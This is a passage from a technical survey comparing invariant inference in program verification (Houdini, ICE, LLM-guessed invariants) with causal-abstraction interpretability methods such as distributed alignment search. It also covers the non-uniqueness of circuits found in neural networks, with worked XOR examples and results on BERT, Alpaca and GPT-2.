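*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that guesses invariants from the program text, without test runs. For each integer field, Houdini guesses all six comparisons (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) with fields declared earlier and with a few constants, such as −1, 0, 1 and the sizes of arrays in the program. It inserts all the guesses at once, runs the ESC/Java checker, deletes every guess that the checker rejects, and repeats this until no more are rejected.

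Houdini needs more than one pass because one guess can depend on another. Suppose the ring buffer had an extra field, last, in which each operation first stores the old value of count. Houdini's guesses would include count ≤ 1 and last ≤ 1. In the first pass, the checker assumes that both hold before an operation. An addition can raise count from 1 to 2, so Houdini deletes count ≤ 1. The guess last ≤ 1 passes because last receives the old value of count, which is still assumed to be at most 1. In the second pass, the checker no longer assumes count ≤ 1, so last ≤ 1 fails too. The guesses count ≥ 0, count ≤ 4, head ≥ 0 and head < 4 survive every pass.

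The surviving guesses are inductive, meaning they hold at the start and every step from a state satisfying them leads to another such state. They therefore hold on runs of any length, including untested runs. Flanagan and Leino also report that Houdini finds the unique largest subset of the original guesses that the checker accepts.

On a commercial program of 36,000 lines, Houdini made 25,703 guesses, of which 31 per cent were valid. Many of these were trivial, such as that an array's length is at least −1. When Houdini also made optimistic guesses about the libraries the program used, its annotations cut ESC/Java's warnings from 3,615 to 774. Many false alarms remained, partly because Houdini cannot guess a condition of the form "A or B". The guarantee is also limited because ESC/Java's designers let it miss some genuine errors to keep it simple.

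### Counterexamples that guide the next guess

Houdini can only delete guesses from its initial list. Garg, Löding and colleagues, in *ICE*, describe a method that builds a new guess after each failure. A program called the learner proposes an invariant on the basis of example states alone, without access to the code. A second program, the teacher, has the code and the property to prove, and it checks the proposal in three ways. Each kind of failure yields its own kind of counterexample:

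- If the proposal excludes a state in which the loop can start, the teacher returns that state as a positive example, which the invariant must include.
- If the proposal includes a state from which the program would finish and violate the desired property, the teacher returns it as a negative example, which the invariant must exclude.
- If one pass through the loop leads from an included state p to an excluded state p′, the teacher returns the pair as an implication. An invariant that includes p must also include p′.

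An example by Garg and colleagues shows why implications are needed. A loop searches an array of 100 cells, moving an index i up from 0, and sets j to 1 when it finds a cell that contains 1. Cell p is known to contain 1, where 25 ≤ p < 75, and the goal is to prove that j = 1 at the end.

Suppose the learner proposes "if i > 50, then j = 1". With p = 25, one pass through the loop can lead from i = 50, j = 0 to i = 51, j = 0. The proposal includes the first state and excludes the second, so it isn't inductive. Excluding the first state or including the second would repair it, but the teacher cannot determine which is right. Earlier methods picked one arbitrarily, which could rule out the simplest invariants. An implication leaves both options open. The invariant "if i > p, then j = 1" satisfies the implication by excluding both states, and it proves the goal.

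The learner will eventually find a correct invariant if it chooses from a finite set of formulas that contains one and proposes only formulas consistent with the counterexamples so far. Each counterexample rules out the formula just proposed, so the learner never proposes the same formula twice.

### Guesses from language models

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a large language model read a program and guess a condition q that holds at the start of one of its loops. A conventional verifier, UAutomizer, then checks in parallel whether q holds on every run and whether the target property holds on every run that satisfies q. If both checks succeed, the target property is proved. A false q wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier has to confirm q independently.

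The guessed invariant must also be strong enough to prove the target property. In an example by Wei and colleagues, that property is that a number x never equals 700. The condition x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700, while "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 problems from SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The verifier confirmed 710 of the invariants proposed by GPT-5.2, more than for any other model. With a limit of 60 seconds per problem, GPT-5.2 and UAutomizer together solved 681 problems, including 21 that UAutomizer alone did not. With a limit of 500 seconds, the gain fell to one problem.

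Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time and found that only 7 involved an incorrect invariant, so false guesses were not the main obstacle. In 19 of the 50, the model had just repeated the target property, which did not help the verifier.

Results depend heavily on the benchmark's difficulty. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, paired with an automated solver, solved every problem in another benchmark, Code2Inv.

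### Learning the map itself

An invariant only separates the states that can occur from the rest, while an abstraction function also gives each state a meaning. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) describes a method that learns something closer to an abstraction function. A learner fits a classifier to sampled steps of a system, sorting concrete states into classes whose members behave alike, apart from stuttering steps. A verifier then checks the result over the whole state space and returns any state that violates the conditions. The classifier is in effect an abstraction function, but its abstract states are its own classes, so it doesn't connect the system to an existing specification.

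*Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021) also builds the abstract model from data. Its algorithm constructs a model from recorded traces, uses a model checker to search for steps of the real system that the model lacks, and extends the model with the resulting traces. The algorithm in *Specification and Inference of Trace Refinement Relations* (2019) starts from two given programs instead, but it infers a relation between their executions, whereas a refinement mapping relates single states.

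In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), a language model fills gaps in proofs that compiler-transformed code refines the original. The prompt forbids changing the theorem or the definitions of the two programs, so the model supplies proof steps but does not decide what counts as refinement.

### What a network lacks

In these systems, a grammar or a model produces the guesses and a separate checker determines which hold on all executions. If the grammar is too small, it may not contain the invariant a proof needs. If it is too large and the checker is sound, the extra guesses only add running time. Without the checker, a larger grammar also leaves more false guesses in the output, as the arithmetic for Daikon showed.

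Several different invariants can pass without causing a problem. For example, suppose a loop starts with x = 3 and adds 7 to x on each iteration. "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" is inductive, and so is "x is not a multiple of 7". Only the second holds at x = 5, but either one proves that x never equals 700, so there is no need to choose between them. Similarly, according to *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement* (2013), data refinement can use any such relation between concrete and abstract states, provided that all the functions use the same one.

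When researchers fit a map to a neural network, their chosen algorithm, layer and set of allowed maps together correspond to the grammar. In Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS), the maps are usually rotations. A sample of interchange interventions corresponds to the execution trace. Failed interventions correct the map during training, much as counterexamples correct an ICE learner, but no teacher searches for the interventions most likely to refute the map.

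Learned alignments lack a checker. Researchers usually score the finished map on further samples, which resembles running Daikon on a second set of tests. They may also accept an IIA below 1, whereas Daikon drops a candidate after a single violation. Researchers can check every pair of base and source inputs for the XOR network, but a network with 20 binary inputs has about a million possible inputs and 1.1 trillion pairs. A proof from the network's weights could in principle cover every pair, but fitting a map does not produce such a proof.

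A checker like those verifiers use would not be enough anyway. It considers only the states that a network reaches without interventions, so it would confirm that the idle unit h3 in the XOR network always equals x AND y.

A verifier uses an invariant to prove something stated in advance, such as x ≠ 700, and the invariant is not needed after that. For a network, the algorithm and its map are the conclusion, so even a complete checker would not establish which algorithm the network runs if two incompatible ones passed.

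## Alignments learned by gradient descent

The first researchers to test causal abstraction in neural networks found their maps by trying different groups of units for each variable of the algorithm, running interchange interventions on them, and keeping the groups with the highest IIA. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger and three co-authors, justified this procedure by showing that causal abstraction holds when interchange interventions on matching parts of the algorithm and the network have matching effects.

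A layer of 32 units contains 601,080,390 groups of 16. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all, at about a second each, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years. For groups of 32 in a layer of 768 units, their estimate is 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. In practice an analyst can try only a few groups, such as runs of neighbouring units, and may miss the best one.

Even a complete search fails if the network spreads a variable over units that also carry other variables. In the AND network described earlier, whose hidden layer rotates the inputs p and q by 20 degrees, the analyst can align p with h1, h2 or both, but each choice fails at least one interchange intervention for p.

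### Rotate, exchange, rotate back

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches over rotations of a layer instead of groups of units. Each variable of the algorithm receives some of the rotated coordinates, and the coordinates left over belong to no variable. An intervention has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base input and on a source input for each variable, and record the layer's activations each time.
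2. Multiply each list of activations by the rotation matrix R.
3. In the rotated base activations, replace each variable's coordinates with those from its source.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of R, put it back in the layer, and run the rest of the network.

Let h(x) be the layer's activations on input x, b the base, and s1 to sk the sources for k variables. Let Pj be the operation that keeps the coordinates of variable j and sets all others to 0, with P0 keeping the leftover coordinates. The new activations are

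h′ = R⁻¹( P0·R·h(b) + P1·R·h(s1) + … + Pk·R·h(sk) ).

With a single variable, P0 and P1 together keep every coordinate, so the formula simplifies to

h′ = h(b) + R⁻¹·P1·R·( h(s1) − h(b) ).

The intervention takes the difference between source and base, and adds only the part of it that lies in the variable's subspace.

### Training the rotation

IIA itself cannot guide gradient descent, because a very small turn of R usually changes no answers and leaves the score exactly where it was. DAS minimises the cross-entropy loss instead. For each training example, the analyst runs the algorithm with the matching exchange and notes its output, called the counterfactual output. The loss is

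−ln(probability that the network gives to the counterfactual output after the exchange),

summed over all examples. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the total, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

In the AND network, one angle θ describes the whole rotation. Suppose p receives the first rotated coordinate, whose axis lies at θ = 10 degrees to the axis of h1. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the numbers are:

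| | h1 | h2 | First rotated coordinate | Second rotated coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| After the exchange | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The last row combines the source's first coordinate with the base's second, and rotating back gives h1 and h2. Their sum, 1.74, is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true".

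Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives "true" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−20m)), where m is h1 + h2 − 1.8. The loss for this pair is then 1.49 at 10 degrees and 0.19 at 20 degrees, so gradient descent increases the angle.

One pair is not enough to train on. At 45 degrees the loss for the same pair is again 0.19, and the network's answer is correct. But with the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1), the exchange at 45 degrees gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true", although q is 0. Over all 16 pairs, the total loss is lowest at about 18 degrees, while the coordinates equal p and q exactly at 20 degrees. IIA can't distinguish these two angles, because it is 1 at every angle from 14 to 23 degrees.

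Before training, the analyst chooses the algorithm, the layer, the number of dimensions for each variable and, if the input is text, the position in it. Gradient descent then learns a rotation, which determines the directions in the layer that those dimensions occupy. To compare two layers or two numbers of dimensions, the analyst trains a separate rotation for each.

After training, the analyst freezes R and measures IIA on pairs that the training did not use. In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained on 640,000 examples and held out 19,200. Training took about eight minutes. Their main tables, however, report IIA on the training data from the best of three runs. Separate graphs show accuracy on unseen examples.

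### Interventions restricted to real inputs

Every value that DAS inserts comes from running the network on some input, so its interventions are input-restricted. Geiger and colleagues define causal abstraction without this restriction, requiring the network and the algorithm to agree after every intervention.

The AND network shows that the difference matters. If we rotate its hidden layer so that the two coordinates equal p and q, and set the first coordinate to 1.5 while q is 0, then h1 + h2 is 1.92 and the network outputs "true". The algorithm outputs "false" whenever q is 0, so the two disagree whichever value of p we assign to 1.5. The network still passes every interchange intervention, because no input produces a first coordinate of 1.5.

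Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call an abstraction "strong" when its definition allows any intervention on the algorithm's variables. A perfect IIA on input-restricted interventions is not enough to show strong abstraction. Even these restricted interventions can put the network in states it doesn't reach on its own, as the exchange in the XOR network showed, so an exchange can succeed through parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

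### Equality between pairs

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z both hold or both fail. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object was a list of random numbers. A small ReLU network learned the task and answered correctly on objects that were not in its training data.

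Three algorithms that solve the task served as hypotheses. One computes w = x and y = z and then compares the results. Another has a single intermediate variable for w = x, and the third merely stores the object w and leaves all the work to the last step. For a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the IIAs were:

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
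|---|---|---|---|
| w = x and y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| w = x only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The object w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Half of the correct answers were "true", so guessing would score 0.50. In layer 1, the algorithm with both equalities fits perfectly. Together, its two variables fill the layer, but IIA was still 0.97 when each had only two dimensions. The best blocks of neighbouring units reached only 0.60. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the closest map that assigns whole units to variables, the score was 0.73. Sutter and colleagues found that the contrast between layers disappears with maps more flexible than linear ones.

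A perfect score for w = x could mean that the network stores whether the objects match, or that it stores the objects themselves and compares them later. If the subspace contains both objects, exchanging all of it transfers both, and therefore also transfers whether they match.

To separate these cases, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace for w = x, looking for a half of it that carries the identity of w. The IIA was 0.51, no better than guessing, and they concluded that the network stores the relation itself. That conclusion relies on a failed search, but the same search succeeded in their next experiment.

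### Entailment between words

In the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues further trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

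The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. One records whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and the other records whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the algorithm reverses the relation between the words.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has a separate list of activations for each token. Geiger and colleagues looked only at the special token that BERT uses for its final classification. Rotating the activations of all tokens together would have required a matrix with about 15 billion entries.

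In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions assigned to each variable, the IIA was 1.00. An algorithm with only the entailment variable also scored 1.00 there. This evidence alone would suggest that BERT computes whether one word entails the other and stores the result.

Using the second rotation, Geiger and colleagues found that half of the entailment subspace carried the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was instead a "data structure" containing the identities of the two words. A later part of the network could still compute the entailment relation from those identities, which would explain why exchanging the whole subspace gave the predicted answers.

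An IIA of 1 showed how swapping the whole subspace affects the output, but it did not show what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues discovered the finer structure only because they had a specific alternative in mind and trained another map to test it.

### Learning the size of the subspace

With DAS, the analyst still has to choose how many dimensions to assign to each variable. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, an exhaustive search for the right number for one variable would require training 1,024 rotations. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this search by introducing Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation.

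The method places the rotated coordinates in a row and gives each variable the stretch between two movable boundaries, c and d. A hard boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, since moving it slightly would usually change nothing. Boundless DAS therefore starts with blurred boundaries. Coordinate number i takes a share M(i) of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

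M(i) = σ((i − c)/β) · σ((d − i)/β), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The temperature β controls the blur. With boundaries at 0 and 3.5 and a temperature of 50, coordinates 3 and 4 both have a share of about 0.26. At a temperature of 0.1, their shares are 0.99 and 0.01, respectively. Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training and then rounded every share to 0 or 1, so the final test used ordinary exchanges.

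They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that researchers at Stanford had trained to follow instructions. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to answer yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
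| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range itself | 0.72 |

For example, suppose the base has an amount of 1.50 and a range of 2.50 to 7.50, and the source has an amount of 9.50 and a range of 3.50 to 8.50. The correct answer is "no" for both. In the algorithm with the lower-limit check, the base fails that check and the source passes it. If the source's result for that check replaces the base's, the algorithm outputs "yes", because 1.50 is also below the base's upper limit of 7.50. A map passes this test if exchanging the corresponding subspace makes Alpaca output "yes" too.

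Wu and colleagues trained separate rotations at seven layers and several token positions, using 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The table gives the best result across these layers and positions and three runs. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the two algorithms that check limits and about 0.60 for the other two, so accounting for these baselines widens the gap between the hypotheses.

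The learned maps also worked on prompts that differed from the training data. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51, without further training. The map for the algorithm with two checks scored 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" came before the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

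These results make it less likely that the map exploited a peculiarity of one prompt. They support the limit checks over the two other candidates, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can test only the algorithms someone thinks of.

### Pronouns in 2026

Boundless DAS remains in use. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to how language models choose a pronoun when a text mentions two people. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day" and a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". The model must then fill in the technician's pronoun in a final sentence.

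Three mechanisms would give three different answers. A model that binds each person to the stated pronoun predicts "they", a model that repeats the most recent pronoun predicts "she", and a model that follows the stereotype for technicians predicts "he".

Trinley and colleagues trained a map for each mechanism in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tried every second layer and kept the one with the highest IIA on their evaluation data, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic. They ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype.

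In Gemma-2-9B, binding and recency both had an IIA of 1.00, although they cannot both be complete accounts of how the model chooses a pronoun. Trinley and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can score equally well on mixed data because they often predict the same pronoun. They therefore built three more data sets, each designed to isolate one mechanism. On the set designed to isolate binding, binding's IIA in Gemma-2-9B fell to 0.52.

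Trinley and colleagues then froze each rotation and tested it on all three sets. The binding and stereotype rotations tended to succeed and fail together, while the recency rotation behaved differently. They conclude that recency has its own subspace and that the other two overlap.

They also report that a combination of the three mechanisms accounts for 91 to 99.5 per cent of model behaviour. This figure measures how closely a separate statistical model, built without the trained rotations, reproduced the probabilities of the pronouns, so it is not an IIA. Leaving binding out of the statistical model often made no difference. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, the fit was 0.961 with or without binding, even though the IIA for binding had reached 0.94. A subspace can therefore pass most interchange interventions for a mechanism even when including that mechanism does not improve predictions of the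 language model's ordinary behaviour.

### A search that failed

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, reports a case in which Boundless DAS found no good map for a hypothesis. Such failures matter because a method that found a good map for every hypothesis would be useless as a test.

The hypothesis came from the addition method taught in schools. When the digits in one column add up to 10 or more, a 1 carries over to the next column. If a model represents this carry in a subspace, exchanging the subspace should change the next digit of the answer.

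In an invented example, the base problem is 1,423 + 2,135 = 3,558, where nothing carries into the tens column, and the source problem is 4,219 + 3,549 = 7,768, where a 1 carries into it. After the exchange, the model should answer 3,568, which differs from the base answer only in the tens digit.

Dalton tested two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one trained on example answers and the other trained further on preferences from a judge model and by reinforcement learning. The training set had 1,024 pairs of problems. Dalton tried four layers and two positions in the model's written working, and used another 256 pairs to select the best combination. On 64 held-out pairs, the IIA was 1.6 per cent (one pair) for the earlier version and 12.5 per cent (eight pairs) for the later one.

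These numbers aren't directly comparable with the scores for Alpaca, where a guess between "yes" and "no" is often right. Here the model had to produce one particular four-digit answer. Even so, exchanging the learned subspace, which took up about half of the layer's dimensions, almost never had the predicted effect. In the earlier version, the exchange also left the other digits intact in only 62.5 per cent of cases.

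The activations did contain some information about carries. Linear classifiers applied to the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71 per cent average accuracy in the earlier version and 74 per cent in the later one, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, as the example of the idle unit in the XOR network illustrates.

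Dalton does not conclude that the models lack a carry variable. The variable may be spread over several tokens or layers, or encoded non-linearly. Training may have missed a good rotation, or the models may add without using a carry of this kind. The small training set may also have contributed to the result, since the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries and Wu and colleagues trained one of the same size on 20,000 examples.

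### Comparison with Hoare's function

The rotation in DAS outputs another list of activations, so it is not an abstraction function. An abstraction function also needs a rule that turns each variable's coordinates into a value, such as "true" when the first coordinate is near 1. DAS doesn't need this rule for intermediate variables because it copies their coordinates from a source input, on which the algorithm's value is known.

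| | Hoare's abstraction function | Alignment map learned by DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The designer of the program writes it. | Gradient descent learns the rotation. The analyst chooses the algorithm, layer and token position and, without Boundless DAS, the size of each subspace. |
| Which states it covers | All concrete states that satisfy the representation invariant. | The rotation applies to any activations in the layer, but the evidence covers only those that arise from sampled inputs and exchanges between them. |
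| Which steps must commute | Every operation, from every state that satisfies the invariant. | The computation from the layer to the output, after an exchange. The test compares only final outputs. |
| What checks it | A proof. | IIA on a sample of held-out pairs. |
| What a success licenses | Any program may use the concrete type in place of the abstract one. | On inputs like those tested, exchanging the subspaces affects the output as the algorithm predicts, about as often as the IIA indicates. |

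A failed proof is also easier to diagnose than a low IIA. If a step of Hoare's proof can't be completed, as with the ring buffer that overwrote its oldest item, the designer can examine that step and find the fault in the code, the invariant or the abstraction function. A low IIA doesn't identify its cause, as the study of carries shows.

Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". This would not be a problem for program verification, but an analyst who wants to know which algorithm a network runs has to find out whether other algorithms also fit.

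## Several algorithms and several locations that fit one network

The XOR network is small enough to compare competing algorithms with it by hand. Its hidden units are h1 = max(0, x + y) and h2 = max(0, x + y − 1), and it outputs 1 if the score h1 − 2·h2 exceeds 0.5.

### Rival readings of the XOR network

On ordinary inputs, h1 is 0, 1 or 2, and h2 is 0 or 1. Exchanging whole units only recombines these values, so every such intervention leaves the hidden layer in one of six states.

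| h1 | h2 | Score | Network's answer | OR | AND | Algorithm's answer | Inputs that produce the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |

The algorithm that outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0 agrees with the network in all six cases. Its IIA is therefore 1, no matter which variables the experimenter exchanges or which inputs serve as sources.

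Another algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the count n = x + y, and outputs 1 if n is 1. Suppose the whole hidden layer represents n, with the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) standing for 0, 1 and 2. Exchanging n then means copying the entire layer from the source, so the network and the algorithm both produce the source's output, and the IIA is 16/16.

This test is easy to pass. Copying a whole layer always produces the source's answer, so any single variable that determines the answer scores 1. Even the ordered pair (x, y) would score 1, although the layer has the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and so can't store their order. The count is better supported than the pair, because a function from hidden states to counts exists and the square commutes.

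The count and the OR-and-AND reading are closely related, since n determines both OR and AND. The difference matters because the OR-and-AND reading predicts the network's answer in all six states, while the count covers only the three that ordinary inputs produce.

The algorithm that computes "x and not y" and "y and not x" fails because it depends on distinguishing (1, 0) from (0, 1). With the base (0, 0), exchanging "x and not y" should change the answer to 1 for the source (1, 0) and leave it at 0 for the source (0, 1), but the network must give the same answer for both sources. Of the exchanges over all 16 pairs, at least five fail in this way for any choice of units, rotation or other map. The IIA is therefore at most 11/16, which an idle unit would also score.

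### A second copy of one unit

Suppose we give the network another hidden unit, h2′, with the same formula as h2, and divide the old weight between them:

score = h1 − h2 − h2′.

The score on every input is unchanged, but AND now has three perfect locations: h2, h2′, or both together. For example, with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), exchanging h2 alone gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the network outputs 0, as the algorithm requires. With the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), the same exchange gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, and the network correctly outputs 1.

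A harder test separates the three. The experimenter exchanges OR and AND at the same time, each with its own source.

| Location of AND | AND exchanged alone | OR and AND exchanged together |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | 16 of 16 | 55 of 64 |
| h2′ | 16 of 16 | 55 of 64 |
| h2 and h2′ | 16 of 16 | 64 of 64 |

In one of the nine failures at h2, the base is (1, 1), OR comes from (0, 1) and AND comes from (0, 0). This gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, while h2′ keeps its base value of 1. The score is 0, so the network outputs 0, but the algorithm has OR = 1 and AND = 0, so it outputs 1. A researcher who preferred the smallest location would keep the single locations h2 and h2′ and discard the pair, the only one of the three that passes both tests.

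Researchers also look for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give the right answers when the experimenter removes the rest. The divided network has only one circuit, counting whole units, because without h2′ the score for (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1 and the answer is wrong. If each copy had the full weight of 2, removing either one would restore the original XOR network, so there would be three circuits. AND would then have only one perfect location, the two copies together, because exchanging only one copy fails in three of the 16 pairs. Counting circuits can therefore lead to a different conclusion about a network's redundancy than counting locations.

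### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues ran this kind of check exhaustively, by computer, on very small networks they trained on Boolean functions such as XOR. They sort the field's methods into two strategies.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, the analyst first looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then asks which logic gate each of its units computes. The circuit must make no errors, and the interpretation must be consistent, meaning that the values read from the units match those in the algorithm. In "what-then-where", the analyst starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network where its variables might be. DAS follows this second strategy, which uses IIA as its test.

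Two explanations count as rivals if they differ in algorithm or location by more than a swap of labels. Because the networks are tiny, Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate instead of relying on a search that might stop at the first success.

In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Working from algorithms to locations, they found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, divided between two candidate algorithms. All 159 were minimal, so the count does not include mappings that only add superfluous units.

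The hand-built XOR network illustrates how one circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. Its unit h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so reading it as a bit requires grouping two of them. Grouping 1 with 2 makes h1 the OR of the inputs. Grouping 0 with 2 makes it their XOR, and the rest of the network then only has to pass h1 on. Both interpretations match the network on all four inputs, but an interchange intervention rules out the XOR one. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), replacing h1 with its source value leaves both units at 1. The network then outputs 0, whereas the XOR interpretation requires 1. Consistency on ordinary runs is a weaker requirement than IIA, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 45,500 and 159.

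Some of the 159 mappings might fail a stricter test that exchanges variables jointly. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, and two of the three locations for AND in the divided network passed the single-variable test but failed when OR changed as well. A joint test would not necessarily reduce the two algorithms to one, though, because the OR-and-AND reading of the hand-built network passes every joint exchange and the count still fits the same network.

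Fewer than 2 per cent of the XOR networks they examined had exactly one perfect mapping, so the 159 mappings were not peculiar to one training run. The counts grew rapidly with width, the number of units in a layer. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

Changes in training made less difference. Méloux and colleagues report that neither longer training nor added noise removed the problem. Training one network on several Boolean functions together reduced the counts, but not reliably to one. Presumably, a network that shares its units among several tasks has fewer left for second copies.

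### From XOR to language models

Rival explanations don't seem to be limited to networks as small as those for XOR, which have a handful of units and four possible inputs. Their number grew with width, and Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits.

Two good circuits for the same task are enough to refute uniqueness, even though nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in GPT-2, a small language model. Their main task is indirect object identification, in which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

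A circuit here is a set of edges, each carrying the output of one model component to another. Chen and colleagues found a first circuit by gradient descent, then searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4 per cent of the total, and each got every example right with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, though this is about twice the 46 or so that two random selections of the same sizes would share. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

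The penalty did not cause most of this. Chen and colleagues ran the search without it 20 times from different random starts, and the resulting circuits used 6,560 different edges in total, only 20 of which appeared in every circuit.

How the experimenter switches off the unused edges matters more. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time and removes those whose loss has little effect, and they varied the arbitrary order in which it visits the model's components. When unused edges were set to zero, 4 per cent of the edges found in at least one run were found in every run. This rose to 29 per cent when unused edges carried values from another input, as in an interchange intervention.

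*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a reason to distrust experiments that set neurons to zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals changed nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons being at their usual level but, as far as Yavuz could tell, did not use them to store anything about the city.

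Chen and colleagues don't regard their work as a simple replication. They point out that Méloux and colleagues studied simple models, whose circuits are not the kind that researchers extract from language models. They think the XOR results are better evidence for superposition than for anything specific to language models. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap.

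### Redundancy or rival mechanisms

A network that contains spare copies of the same components will have many circuits, even though there is only one algorithm to explain. The copy of h2, for example, increased the number of locations without adding a new algorithm.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the variety in language models is of this sort. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers deliberately varied only how common the tokens were in the training data.

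The circuits extracted for rare and common tokens had different edges, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly for tokens of the same frequency. Edges that appeared only for one frequency also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, a core common to most frequencies recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance, and interchange interventions between rare and common tokens gave the results expected if both used the same computation. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one circuit more or less at random from a set of interchangeable ones. When several edges can serve the same function, a procedure that removes edges one by one keeps some and drops others, and small differences in the data can determine which ones remain.

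Their tests can also detect real differences. They trained small models to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. By removing components, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the models. The tests then showed that the circuits for the two cues differed in both function and structure.

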